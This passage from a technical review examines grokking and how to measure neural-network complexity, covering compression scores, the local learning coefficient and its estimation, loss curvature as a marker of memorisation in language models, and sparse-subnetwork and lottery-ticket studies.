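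Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking and not its cause. Their experiments support this for low rank imposed from the start, but that limit also makes early learning harder. Encouraging simplicity only after memorisation might have a different effect. *a simple method for accelerating grokking*, a 2026 LessWrong post, reports fewer steps to convergence after adding a penalty on the sum of the singular values once the network had overfitted. Mehendale and Chopra applied the same kind of penalty from the first step in their network with one hidden layer, and it delayed grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200. The two results are compatible because the penalties were applied at different times, although the LessWrong result is informal.

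The same doubt applies to the claim by DeMoss and colleagues that their regulariser causes grokking. Networks with the regulariser grokked and networks without any regularisation did not, but networks with only weight decay also grokked. The comparison shows that the entropy penalty makes networks more compressible, but not what it adds to generalisation.

### When to measure

Compression can lag behind generalisation, so the result depends on when it is measured. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) measured the effective rank of the embedding in networks learning modular arithmetic. In the multilayer perceptrons, the rank at the moment of grokking was three to five times its final value, and it took at least 10,000 more steps to settle. Two of these networks, with slightly different limits on their weight norm, had almost the same rank at that moment, about 46 and 48. The rank of one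 stayed at about 42, and that network only partly generalised, while the rank of the other fell to about 12.

The lag depends on the architecture. A transformer had completed 87% of its fall in rank by the time it grokked. Adding only LayerNorm, which rescales the activations inside the network, reduced this to 25%. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) moved LayerNorm to different places in a transformer and found that the compressibility of the learned features largely followed how the networks grokked. Truong exempts DeMoss and colleagues from the criticism because they tracked complexity throughout training. But sorting networks by a single measurement requires knowing that the compression has finished.

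### Other compressors

Several later studies estimate complexity without using the loss. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. They replaced each weight with one of four symbols, according to its quartile within its layer, and cut the matrices into 4 × 4 blocks. They scored each block's complexity from a table of how often small computer programs print it, since many short programs print simple patterns. The network's score is the sum, over all distinct blocks, of the block's score and log₂ of the number of times it occurs. This score was high from step 100 to step 1,000, while the network memorised, dropped sharply by step 10,000 and was lowest at step 100,000. Shrinking all the weights in a layer by the same factor would not change the symbols, so such shrinkage alone cannot explain the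 drop.

Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, point out a weakness of such block scores. The tables cover only small blocks of 0s and 1s, and only 65,536 binary 4 × 4 blocks exist. By their formula, about 3 million random weights are enough for 95% of these to appear. Beyond that, the score mostly counts repeats. Their own method rounds each weight to a whole number, writes it in binary and scores each binary digit separately across the network. They report that this score falls as networks learn, rises when they overfit and follows the delayed generalisation in grokking. Training mainly affected the leading digits, which is consistent with the view that the trailing ones are noise.

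These scores are highest for random weights, whereas the complexity that DeMoss and colleagues measure is near zero before training. They differ because a block score describes the weights as they are, while a loss-based score describes only the part that the network's fit depends on. Both can fall during grokking even though they behave differently before it.

The result also depends on how one removes detail. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026 preprint) took transformers that had grokked addition and multiplication together, and subtracted the starting weights from the final ones. Keeping only the strongest 64 of the difference's 128 components gave chance accuracy, while keeping all of them gave over 99%. The subtraction may explain why this seems to contradict the low rank found elsewhere. If weight decay has erased the random starting weights, the difference still contains them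 with the sign reversed, and random matrices cannot be cut to half their rank without large errors.

Two networks that have learned the same rule can also differ in how much they can be compressed. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compared networks that grokked modular addition with networks that learned it steadily, and found similar features in both. It then set the smallest weights to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. In one setting where the network learned steadily, removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by 5%, which was five times the best compression found in the main experiments. Compressed size therefore depends on how a network was trained as well as on whether it has learned the rule.

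## The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast the volume of low-loss weights around a solution shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens. A lower value means a simpler solution, whose weights can be stated less precisely while keeping the loss low. Unlike the LLC, a network's compressed size depends on the compressor, because each compressor removes detail differently. The idea of the LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book.

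### How fast the volume shrinks

Suppose a network has a single weight w, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and its loss is w². The loss stays below a tolerance t when w lies between −√t and √t, so the share of possible values that qualify is √t, or t^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near its minimum and the share is t^(1/4). The exponent of t is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which most papers write as λ.

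| Loss | Share of weights with loss below 0.01 | Share with loss below 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 10% | 1% | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 1% | 0.1% | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 32% | 10% | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.8% | 0.008% | 1 |
| (w₁w₂)² | 33% | 5.6% | 1/2 |

Making the valley steeper does not change λ. With a loss of 100w² instead of w², a tenth as many weights have a loss within either tolerance, but as the tolerance decreases, their share shrinks at the same rate.

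In the last row, the network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the right answer is always zero. Either weight can take any value if the other is close enough to zero. At the tighter tolerance, this leaves about 700 times as many settings as when both weights have to be near zero.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give the general law. As t approaches zero, the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within t of the solution's own is about

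V(t) = c × t^λ × (ln(1/t))^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In the table, m is 2 in the last row and 1 in the others.

If a model has d weights and the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from the solution, then λ is d/2. Statisticians call such a model regular. Neural networks are singular, which means, roughly, that different weights can compute the same function. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. This redundancy brings λ below d/2.

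### From volume to bits

Telling a receiver which region of weight space to use takes −log₂ V bits, where V is the region's share of the total volume. A region with 1% of the volume takes 6.6 bits. By the volume law, the number of bits is about λ log₂(1/t) for a tolerance t, so halving t adds about λ bits.

The best tolerance depends on the number of training examples, n. If the average loss is t too high, describing n examples takes nt more nats. At t = 1/n, this is 1 nat for any n, and a tighter tolerance would add more nats to the description of the weights than it saves on the data. The weights therefore take about λ log n nats. For a regular model with d parameters, this is the classical MDL result, (d/2) log n, so λ replaces half the number of parameters.

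Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn this argument into a theorem. In their two-part code, the sender and receiver share a finite list of probability distributions that covers everything the network can express, to within the tolerance. The codeword for each distribution has a length of −log of the share of weight space that computes nearly the same distribution. On average over the long run, no code beats one built on the true source, and the two-part code exceeds that code's length by

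λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. The proof requires that the network can represent the source exactly, that the examples are independent, and that no probability comes arbitrarily close to zero. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language.

For the one-layer transformer that learns addition modulo 113, (d/2) log₂ n is about 1.3 million bits. If we ignore the bounded term, λ would have to be below about 1,500 for the network's description to be shorter than the 17,400-bit table of answers.

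The same formula describes a trade-off between fit and complexity. In nats, the total length is roughly n times the average loss, plus λ ln n. A solution with an LLC of 50 has a shorter total length than one with an LLC of 100 and a loss 0.01 lower, but only up to about 55,000 examples, after which the better-fitting solution has the shorter total. When two solutions fit equally well, as a memorising and a generalising network do on their training data, the one with the lower LLC has the shorter description. Once n is large enough, it also holds more of the Bayesian posterior (the probability of each weight setting given the data).

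Singular learning theory defines λ using the expected loss on new examples. A memorising solution is not at a minimum of that loss, so experiments on grokking instead measure the volume of weights with low training loss. This treats the training set as the whole data distribution.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced an estimator in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) that takes a random walk from the trained weights. Each step combines a gradient step on a random batch of examples, some random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. This is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. After many steps, the walk should visit weights w with probability proportional to

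exp(−nβ × L(w) − (γ/2) × ‖w − w*‖²),

where w* is the starting point, L is the training loss, β sets how strongly the loss counts against the noise, and γ is the strength of the pull. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss on the walk − loss at w*).

Without the pull, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the formula returns 1/2 and 1/4.

The pull keeps the walk close to the solution, but it also lowers the estimate. For a loss of w² with nβ = 30, the estimate is 0.50 when γ is 0.01 and 0.08 when γ is 300. Both values of γ have been used in experiments with nβ = 30. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used 0.01 for small transformers, which was chosen after a sweep over settings. Urdshals and colleagues used 300 for language models and got estimates in the hundreds for networks with millions to billions of weights.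 They list these unrealistic estimates among the estimator's problems. They also say that theory supports only one setting of β, which was too small to give stable estimates for their models.

Researchers can check the estimator on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and whose true λ is known. It can be accurate there, but the right step size varies with the network and the position in weight space. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), some runs failed because the walk diverged. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared several samplers on these networks and found that SGLD underestimated λ at more degenerate solutions, where more directions leave the loss nearly unchanged. If generalising solutions are more degenerate, this bias would exaggerate the drop in LLC during grokking. Two samplers with adaptive step sizes overestimated λ at less degenerate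 solutions.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the estimator on simpler models. For products of two matrices with a limited rank, the estimates followed the theoretical curve but were roughly 13% too low. For polynomials, which are regular models, they fell below the theoretical value of half the number of coefficients. A likely reason is that the inputs were restricted to a short interval, where high powers have almost no effect. If |x| is at most 0.5, x²⁰ is below one in a million, so its coefficient can change a great deal before the loss moves. The true LLC is defined as the loss tolerance approaches zero, but the sampler works at a finite tolerance and largely misses the effect of such coefficients. Lakkapragada suggests instead that the short interval lets different polynomials compute the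 same function, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval.

### Rounding the weights of language models

Urdshals and colleagues compared LLC estimates with how much compression language models could withstand. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They rounded every weight to an evenly spaced grid and looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Models with higher LLCs needed finer grids. For each model, the number of grid intervals rose linearly with the LLC over a range of checkpoints, with an R² of at least 0.98.

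The correlation is strong partly because Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of each fit, and a good fit is easier to get over a selected range than over the whole of training. The LLC and the required number of intervals also both rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of intervals against the training step instead of the LLC gives similar curves, so the data cannot separate the effect of the LLC from that of training time.

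The straight line also differs from the one their theory predicts. Their argument gives the number of bits needed per weight as

(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε),

where ε is the permitted rise in loss. The number of bits is the logarithm of the number of intervals, but the fits use the number of intervals itself. At ε = 0.5, the formula gives λ/d bits, which can never exceed half a bit and is almost zero for the estimated values of λ. Even a grid of two values takes a full bit per weight. The experiment therefore supports the LLC as an indicator of which checkpoints are harder to round, but not as a count of the bits they need.

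Other kinds of compression gave weaker results:

- **Factorisation.** Urdshals and colleagues split weight matrices into components and dropped the weakest. Models with higher LLCs mostly had to keep more, but in the 6.9-billion-weight model the required share levelled off late in training while the LLC kept rising.
- **Cruder rounding.** When the largest weight set the range of the grid, the required number of intervals still rose with the LLC, but the straight-line fits were worse.
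- **Noise.** Models with higher LLCs mostly tolerated less noise if it was proportional to each weight. With noise of the same size for every weight, the relation was more complicated, probably because the weights themselves changed in size during training.
- **Pruning.** Removing attention heads at random and retraining gave curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

In most of the Pythia models, the LLC rose smoothly during training. A rise in LLC is not by itself evidence of memorisation, since a network that learns more rules also needs a longer description. As with the linear mapping number, LLC comparisons are meaningful only between networks that fit the data about equally well.

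### The coefficient during grokking

A hackathon project in October 2023 gave the clearest contrast between memorising and generalising. It trained small networks on addition modulo p and on random tables in which the order of the inputs did not matter. For networks that generalised on addition, the estimated LLC grew in proportion to p, was within about a factor of two of the theoretical value, and hardly depended on whether a network used four frequencies or seven. For networks that memorised random tables, the estimate grew roughly with p², as the number of answers does. Up to p = 25, it matched the number of memorised answers almost exactly, apart from a constant.

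This comparison is missing from the work on linear mapping numbers, although the two groups of networks compared here had different tasks. The project also measured the LLC during training and reported that it tracked the test loss despite using only training data. A commenter could not find the transition in the curves. Test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, while the LLC only began to rise more steeply. The falling training loss could explain that steeper rise. LLC estimates are also less reliable during training, because the theory assumes that the walk starts from a minimum.

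Lakkapragada built on this project with many more networks, training 500 on 40% of the table for addition modulo 53. The analysis covers only the 168 that grokked. Lakkapragada estimated the LLC of each network before and after grokking and shows the changes in a histogram, but does not give their mean or the number of networks whose LLC rose. The LLCs of the 332 networks that did not grok could have shown whether the LLC also changes without generalisation, but the paper does not report them.

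Lakkapragada mainly aimed to predict how long grokking takes from the change in free energy, which is n times the loss plus λ log n. The paper reports a consistent slope but a low R². It defines the change as the earlier value minus the later one, which should be positive because free energy is supposed to fall, but then treats the change as negative. This makes the direction of the slope hard to interpret.

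Cullen and colleagues provide the best evidence that the LLC falls during grokking. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units and x² activations on addition modulo 53, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. While training accuracy stayed almost constant, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. DeMoss and colleagues found the same pattern in their bzip2-based complexity measure.

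Cullen and colleagues also estimated the total curvature of the loss, the sum of its second derivatives over all the weights. It rose and fell with the LLC until the network had generalised. Afterwards, the LLC kept falling until it plateaued, while the curvature rose again. They suggest that the network was using fewer directions but had become more sensitive along those that remained.

The final LLC grew in proportion to both the modulus and the number of hidden units, even though networks of every width generalised, so no fixed LLC value can separate memorising from generalising networks across architectures. The experiment also lacks a memorising network of the same width for comparison, because every network had the same rule to learn.

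Cullen and colleagues' theory doesn't establish that memorising solutions have higher LLCs, so the case for a drop in LLC depends on the measurements. For a network with K hidden units, their formulas put the LLC of the memorising solution between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, and that of a typical generalising solution at ½K(3p − 1). With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorising solution's LLC is between about 2,800 and 27,100, and the generalising solution's is higher, at about 80,900. The memorising formula holds the first layer fixed and counts only the second, which may explain part of the discrepancy. They also point out that a generalising network may use fewer distinct hidden units than it has. By their formula, its LLC would be below the whole memorising range only if it used 35 or fewer of the 1,024.

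### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

Even a perfect estimate of the LLC would not explain why low-LLC solutions should generalise. Joar Skalse makes this objection in the LessWrong post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. The theory proves that low-LLC solutions come to dominate as data grow. To explain generalisation, it would also have to show that these solutions compute simple functions, and whether they do depends on how the model maps weights to functions. The theorems cover any singular model that meets their conditions, including ones that generalise badly.

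Skalse's example is a model that fits degree-four polynomials, with each coefficient written as a product of one to five weights. Its only training point is (1, 1), which the constant 1 and x⁴ both fit. Skalse arranges the products so that a complicated solution stays unchanged along more directions in weight space than a simple one does, and concludes that the model is biased towards the complicated one.

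The example does not change λ, because a product of several weights near zero has the same λ as a single weight, as in the last row of the first table. Only the logarithmic factor is larger. The argument does hold for a slightly different model, a³ + bx. This model equals the constant 1 when a = 1 and b = 0, and equals the function x when a = 0 and b = 1. Because a is cubed, the loss stays small over a much wider range of a around 0 than around 1. If the loss is the squared difference from the target function, λ is 2/3 for x and 1 for the constant, so the model is biased towards the less simple function.

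Daniel Murfet, one of the researchers behind the LLC estimator, replied by distinguishing two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, and he thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering it. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on real data. He agrees that the theory does not explain this, but thinks it reduces the problem to explaining why networks have a low λ and a low value of one related quantity on such data. Skalse accepted this as an accurate statement of the criticism.

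Other commenters called the polynomial example pathological, because its redundancy is much the same everywhere in weight space. In a ReLU network, some redundancy appears only when the function becomes simpler. If two neighbouring linear pieces line up, for example, the switching point between them can move without changing the output. Skalse agreed that the example was artificial and that a low LLC almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but maintained that the theory does not prove this link, which has to be assumed separately.

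Skalse's own explanation is that far more weight settings compute simple functions (those with low Kolmogorov complexity) than complicated ones. A commenter replied that any simple way of turning weights into functions has this bias, including polynomial models that generalise badly. The explanation therefore also leaves open what is special about neural networks.

A result in a footnote to Lakkapragada suggests that the problem also occurs outside artificial examples. In fitting sine waves, a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower LLC than a generalising linear model built from sines and cosines. The footnote gives no figures, and the two models had different architectures. One reply to Skalse suggests comparing a model's LLC only with the highest value possible in the same architecture, which would rule out this comparison.

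### Curvature and recitation in language models

Large language models memorise some passages and handle other text by shared rules, and a single number for the whole network cannot show which parts of it do each. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorisation from shared rules within the weights. They used the curvature of the loss, which is its second derivative. Unlike the LLC, curvature changes when one rescales the weights in a way that leaves the network's function the same.

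Earlier work had found high curvature around individual memorised examples, since a small change to the weights can destroy the exact match. Merullo and colleagues argue that the pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many examples. If a direction in weight space has a curvature of 100 for one example in 1,000 and zero for the rest, its average curvature is 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every example has an average of 1. Directions used for only one example therefore look flat on average, while those shared by many inputs have higher average curvature.

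To find these directions, they recorded the inputs to each weight matrix and the gradients at its outputs over about 20 million tokens. They then used the K-FAC approximation, which combines the main directions of the inputs and gradients to estimate the curvature of each component of the matrix. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, they kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and removed the rest.

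They compared this edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove, and with removing the components with the smallest singular values. The table gives the share of known memorised passages that the model still reproduced exactly. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Edit | Training passages recited | Historical quotes recited | Perplexity |
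|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Low curvature removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Weak singular components removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

Removing low-curvature components worked much better than BalancedSubnet on the quotes, which were not among the examples used to train BalancedSubnet. But removing weak singular components, which doesn't require computing curvature, worked almost as well in this model. The difference was larger in a model with 1 billion weights, which still reproduced 27.7% of the quotes after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the removal of weak singular components. Ranking components by curvature requires no labels, although Merullo and colleagues used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

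An image classifier allowed a cleaner test because 10% of its training images had random labels. Before the edit, it gave the memorised wrong label for 81.6% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the wrong label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier had evidently learned a rule that worked for most of the mislabelled images, but the memorised labels had been overriding it.

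Besides recitation, the edit damaged the language model's factual recall and mathematics. The model kept 74% to 86% of its original score on questions that required recalled facts and 66% to 74% on mathematics, compared with 95% to 106% on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Among recalled facts, accuracy fell most on rare ones. It fell by 78% on naming companies' chief executives but hardly changed on common facts.

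Low average curvature does not identify memorisation alone, since it can also mark rule-based computation such as arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues say the model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or it may calculate using precise directions that few other inputs use. Average curvature separates computation that many inputs share from computation that few inputs use, and the latter can include applying a rule.

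The local learning coefficient (LLC) of a large model could miss much of what the model has memorised, perhaps because the LLC estimate uses the average loss. A direction in parameter space that matters for one passage among billions hardly affects that average at any practical tolerance.

Curvature with respect to the input rather than the weights has a similar limitation. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied image generators and found that a model starts to memorise at about the step where its curvature on held-out images separates from its curvature on training images. But for individual images, the curvature did not reflect how many copies the model produced.

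## Sparse subnetworks

Counting the neurons a network needs is a simpler way to estimate its complexity than sampling the loss around its weights. If a few neurons give the same answers as the whole network, a description of the network can leave out the rest. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) reports that the number of neurons needed falls to six or eight when a network groks a small logical task. It is less clear whether needing few neurons means having a short description, and later work casts doubt on whether sparsity causes generalisation.

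### Parity of three hidden bits

Each input in Merrill and colleagues' task is a list of 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label is the product of three of them, so it is −1 when one or all three of those numbers are −1. The data doesn't show which three matter, and none of them alone gives any information about the label. The training set has 1,000 random examples, out of about a trillion possible inputs. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, using weight decay, in five runs with different random seeds.

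The method ranks hidden neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removes the smallest first. The effective sparsity is the smallest number of hidden neurons that reproduces the full network's predictions on every input in a chosen set, so a lower value means a sparser network. One weakness is that shrinking a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and enlarging its outgoing weight by the same factor moves it down the ranking without changing any output.

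The networks fitted the training set early, while their test accuracy stayed near chance. When test accuracy later jumped to 100%, the effective sparsity fell by orders of magnitude, ending at 6 in three runs and 8 in the other two. This drop can be detected using only the training inputs. The pattern was the same with a tenth of the weight decay and with four hidden bits instead of three.

Merrill and colleagues then traced the surviving neurons back through training. Until shortly before grokking, these neurons had about the same average weight norm as the others. Their norms then grew rapidly while those of the other neurons slowly decayed. The neurons that had dominated during memorisation grew slightly and then died out. From the transition onwards, the surviving group alone could reproduce the network's test predictions, and the rest of the network matched them less and less.

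Merrill and colleagues interpret this as competition between a dense subnetwork that generalises poorly and a sparse one that generalises well. They think the growth in norm probably causes the sparse subnetwork to take over, but they did not test this by changing the norms directly. They also attribute the sparsification to weight decay. If so, a network that keeps memorising might become sparse too, but the experiment cannot test this because all the parity networks generalised.

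The numbers 6 and 8 may indicate how the networks compute parity. Three bits have eight possible patterns, so eight neurons can each detect one pattern, and the output layer can then add or subtract their signals. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a network that needs only six neurons, and they speculate that training finds variants of these two designs. A reviewer showed them that four are enough. If X is the sum of the three relevant inputs, then

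1 + 2σ(X − 1) − σ(X + 1) − σ(−X − 1)

equals their product, where σ is the ReLU function and the constant 1 comes from a neuron that is always on. Training never found this solution, so even on this small task it did not reach the smallest network.

The dense network that comes before grokking may not purely memorise either. Merrill and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on modular addition and division. Before grokking, accuracy on unseen problems was near zero for division but above chance for addition. The addition accuracy matched what a lookup table of the training data would achieve if it ignored the order of the two numbers. This match is the only evidence, but it suggests that the networks had learned that order doesn't matter in addition long before they learned the rest of the task.

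### Six neurons and a thousand labels

Each hidden neuron in the parity network has 40 incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight. Six neurons therefore have 252 parameters, which take about 2,000 bits at 8 bits each. The 1,000 training labels take only 1,000 bits. If the receiver knows that the label is the product of three inputs, the sender only has to name which three. There are 9,880 possible choices, so this takes about 13 bits.

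The table also gives the bound on test error, without its small terms, for a description that fits every training example. Guessing has an error of 0.5.

| Description | Bits | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 neurons | 336,000 | 233 |
| Six neurons with all their weights | about 2,000 | 1.4 |
| List of the training labels | 1,000 | 0.69 |
| Six neurons, relevant inputs only | about 250 | 0.17 |
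| Names of the three inputs | about 13 | 0.01 |

Going from 1,000 neurons to six makes the description 167 times shorter, but still twice as long as the list of labels. It becomes shorter than the list only if the sender can also leave out the 222 weights on the irrelevant inputs. The remaining 30 weights take 240 bits, plus 13 to specify which inputs they belong to. The sender can leave out the 222 weights only if they are close enough to zero, which we can't determine from the number of neurons.

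In terms of bit capacity, having few neurons does not rule out memorisation either. Six neurons could store 1,000 random labels at about 4 bits per weight, although training might never find such a solution. Abudy and colleagues' experiments also showed that sparsity differs from short description length, since an L1 penalty, which favours zero weights, selected worse networks than a penalty on description length.

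### Sparse in frequencies but not in neurons

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered solves addition modulo 113 in a very simple way, but uses most of its neurons to do so. Of the 512 neurons in its middle layer, 433 each respond almost entirely to one of just five frequencies, so the network looks sparse only when we describe it in terms of frequencies.

Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and 56 waves, each with its own frequency, strength and starting point. The Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave. In the weights that represent the input numbers, only six of the 56 frequencies have noticeable strength, and the later layers use only five of those. Specifying five frequencies out of 56 takes about 22 bits.

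The network needs more than one frequency because a single frequency barely separates neighbouring answers. With only one, the cosine for the highest-scoring wrong answer is 99.8% as high as for the right answer.

The saving is easiest to see in the weights that connect the middle layer to the answers. Combined into one matrix, they contain 113 × 512, or 57,856, numbers. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. This leaves 5,120 numbers, ten for each neuron. For each of the 433 single-frequency neurons, only two of the ten matter. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

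Sparsity therefore depends on the basis, the set of vectors used to express the weights. For any single list of numbers, one can choose a basis in which only one entry is non-zero, but the receiver then needs a description of the basis too. The Fourier basis is a fair choice because a short program generates it and it does not depend on the trained weights. Parity has a similar basis, made up of products of subsets of the inputs, in which the entire rule is one term.

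A compressor can benefit from this structure without knowing the right basis in advance. DeMoss and colleagues built one that drops weak singular components, and a matrix made from ten directions has at most ten singular components in any basis. This method would miss a sparse pattern that has high rank.

Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to follow how the rule formed. They removed these frequencies from the network's outputs and measured the loss on the training set, which they call the excluded loss. It began to rise at about epoch 1,400, which shows that the network was starting to use the rule for pairs it had memorised. Training and test loss hardly changed until about epoch 9,400. Test loss then fell suddenly, and the weights became much sparser in the Fourier basis as weight decay removed what remained of the memorising solution. In this network, most of the rule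 formed before the weights became much sparser.

This analysis requires knowing the final solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. It also notes that researchers typically derive the measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measures are more useful for explaining how a known rule formed than for finding out whether an unfamiliar network has learned a rule.

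### Memorising and generalising neurons in one network

A network can memorise wrong labels and still generalise. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on half of the table for addition modulo 97, after replacing 35% of the training labels with random ones. Without regularisation, the network fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and also reached nearly 100% accuracy on unseen pairs.

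To find out which neurons did what, they applied the Fourier transform to each neuron's weights and calculated the inverse participation ratio,

Σ|fᵢ|⁴ / (Σ|fᵢ|²)²,

where fᵢ is the strength of the i-th Fourier component. The ratio is 1 if one component has all the strength, 1/4 if four share it equally, and 1/97 if all 97 do. For each neuron, Doshi and colleagues averaged the ratio over the weights from the first number, the weights from the second and the weights to the answers.

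The neurons fell into two groups, one with high values and one with low values. Removing neurons from the lowest value upwards destroyed the network's accuracy on the wrong labels but left it high on unseen pairs and correctly labelled training pairs. When neurons were removed from the highest value downwards, the network still reproduced the wrong labels but no longer applied the rule. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because removing either group left the other's function largely intact.

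Doshi and colleagues' network also shows why a single description length for a whole network can be misleading. No code can reliably encode the 4,704 partly random training labels in much less than about 15,000 bits, so a network that fits them all must contain roughly that much information, although the rule itself takes only a few hundred bits to state. The network therefore has a long description even though it generalises almost perfectly. We can explain this only by measuring the descriptions of the rule and the stored exceptions separately.

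Weight decay and dropout kept the network from fitting the wrong labels. With strong enough weight decay, it matched about 65% of the training labels and still answered almost every unseen pair correctly. It also gave the true answers for the mislabelled training pairs. Regularisation turned memorising neurons into generalising ones, which spread the rule across nearly the whole layer rather than concentrating it in a few neurons. Doshi and colleagues point out that dropout favours such redundancy, because a rule spread over many neurons still works when some of them are dropped.

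With batch normalisation, the network instead kept its memorising neurons and scaled down their outputs, so counting the neurons of each kind would not have shown the change. The method partly worked on one-layer transformers and three-layer networks, where weight decay again favoured periodic weights. It depends on knowing that the rule is periodic, and a neuron that implemented some other rule could score as low as one that memorises.

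### Lottery tickets

If sparsity itself makes networks generalise, removing weights should help regardless of which ones are removed. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) tested this using Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's idea of lottery tickets. They obtained each ticket by training a network, removing the smallest weights, resetting the others to their original random values and training again. The choice of which weights to keep is called the mask.

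The main task was addition modulo 67, with 40% of the 2,211 pairs used for training. When the mask came from a network that had already grokked, the retrained network generalised almost as soon as it fitted the training set. Masks taken before the network had generalised did not lead to full generalisation. Removing about 70% of the weights shortened the delay most, while removing 90% prevented generalisation.

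The masked networks are sparse and start with a smaller weight norm than ordinary ones, so Minegishi and colleagues tested each property separately. When they scaled down the initial weights of full networks to match the masked networks' norm, the full networks generalised much later than the masked ones. They also removed the same share of weights before training, either at random or with one of three standard pruning methods. The networks pruned with the standard methods did worse than the full network, and in some cases worse than those pruned at random.

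These controls show that sparsity alone is not enough. Sparsity may still matter when training selects the connections, which is closer to what Merrill and colleagues observed. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the network must find a good structure, but "good structure" is partly a label for whatever the controls leave unexplained. They also find that the masked networks trained on addition develop periodic weights early, as the Fourier solution would predict.

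The mask also contains a lot of information. The embedding and first layer together have 57,500 weights, and specifying which 60% of them to remove takes up to about 56,000 bits, compared with about 5,400 for the training answers. Since the mask comes from a network that has already generalised, it can preserve much of what that network learned, even after the weights return to their random values.

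In their most striking experiment, they started with a network that had memorised the training set and used gradient descent to learn which weights to remove, leaving the others unchanged. Test accuracy rose to an average of 92% after 2,000 epochs, so the memorising network already contained the weights for a good solution. But the same caution applies here, because choosing which weights to keep is also a form of learning, and the choice takes many bits to describe. Ordinary training with weight decay reached 100% in fewer epochs, and combining the two methods gave the fastest early improvement.

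### Sparse double descent

Removing weights can also make a network generalise worse. In *Sparse Double Descent* (2022), He, Xie and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with 20%, 40% or 80% wrong labels. They removed weights in steps and retrained the network after each step. As the network became sparser, test accuracy fell, then rose, then fell again when too few weights were left to learn the task.

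During the first fall in test accuracy, the network could still fit most of the training labels, including the wrong ones. It had fewer weights than before but generalised worse, so the number of remaining weights ranks these networks in the wrong order. Test accuracy recovered at high sparsity, generally above 90%, where the network could no longer fit all the wrong labels. With more wrong labels, the first fall came at lower sparsity, as expected if storing them takes more weights.

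The pattern appeared even when He and colleagues removed weights at random, so it does not depend on a particular pruning method. They rarely saw it without wrong labels, so it is limited evidence about clean tasks such as parity. They suggest that the drop in a clean dataset may be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, or may occur in a narrow range of sparsity that most studies skip.

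Some results from He and colleagues also count against a simple account of lottery tickets. At certain levels of sparsity, networks with new random starting weights did better than networks with the same mask and their original starting weights. When they restored the missing weights and continued training, the networks overfitted again, so sparsity had limited memorisation only while those weights were missing.

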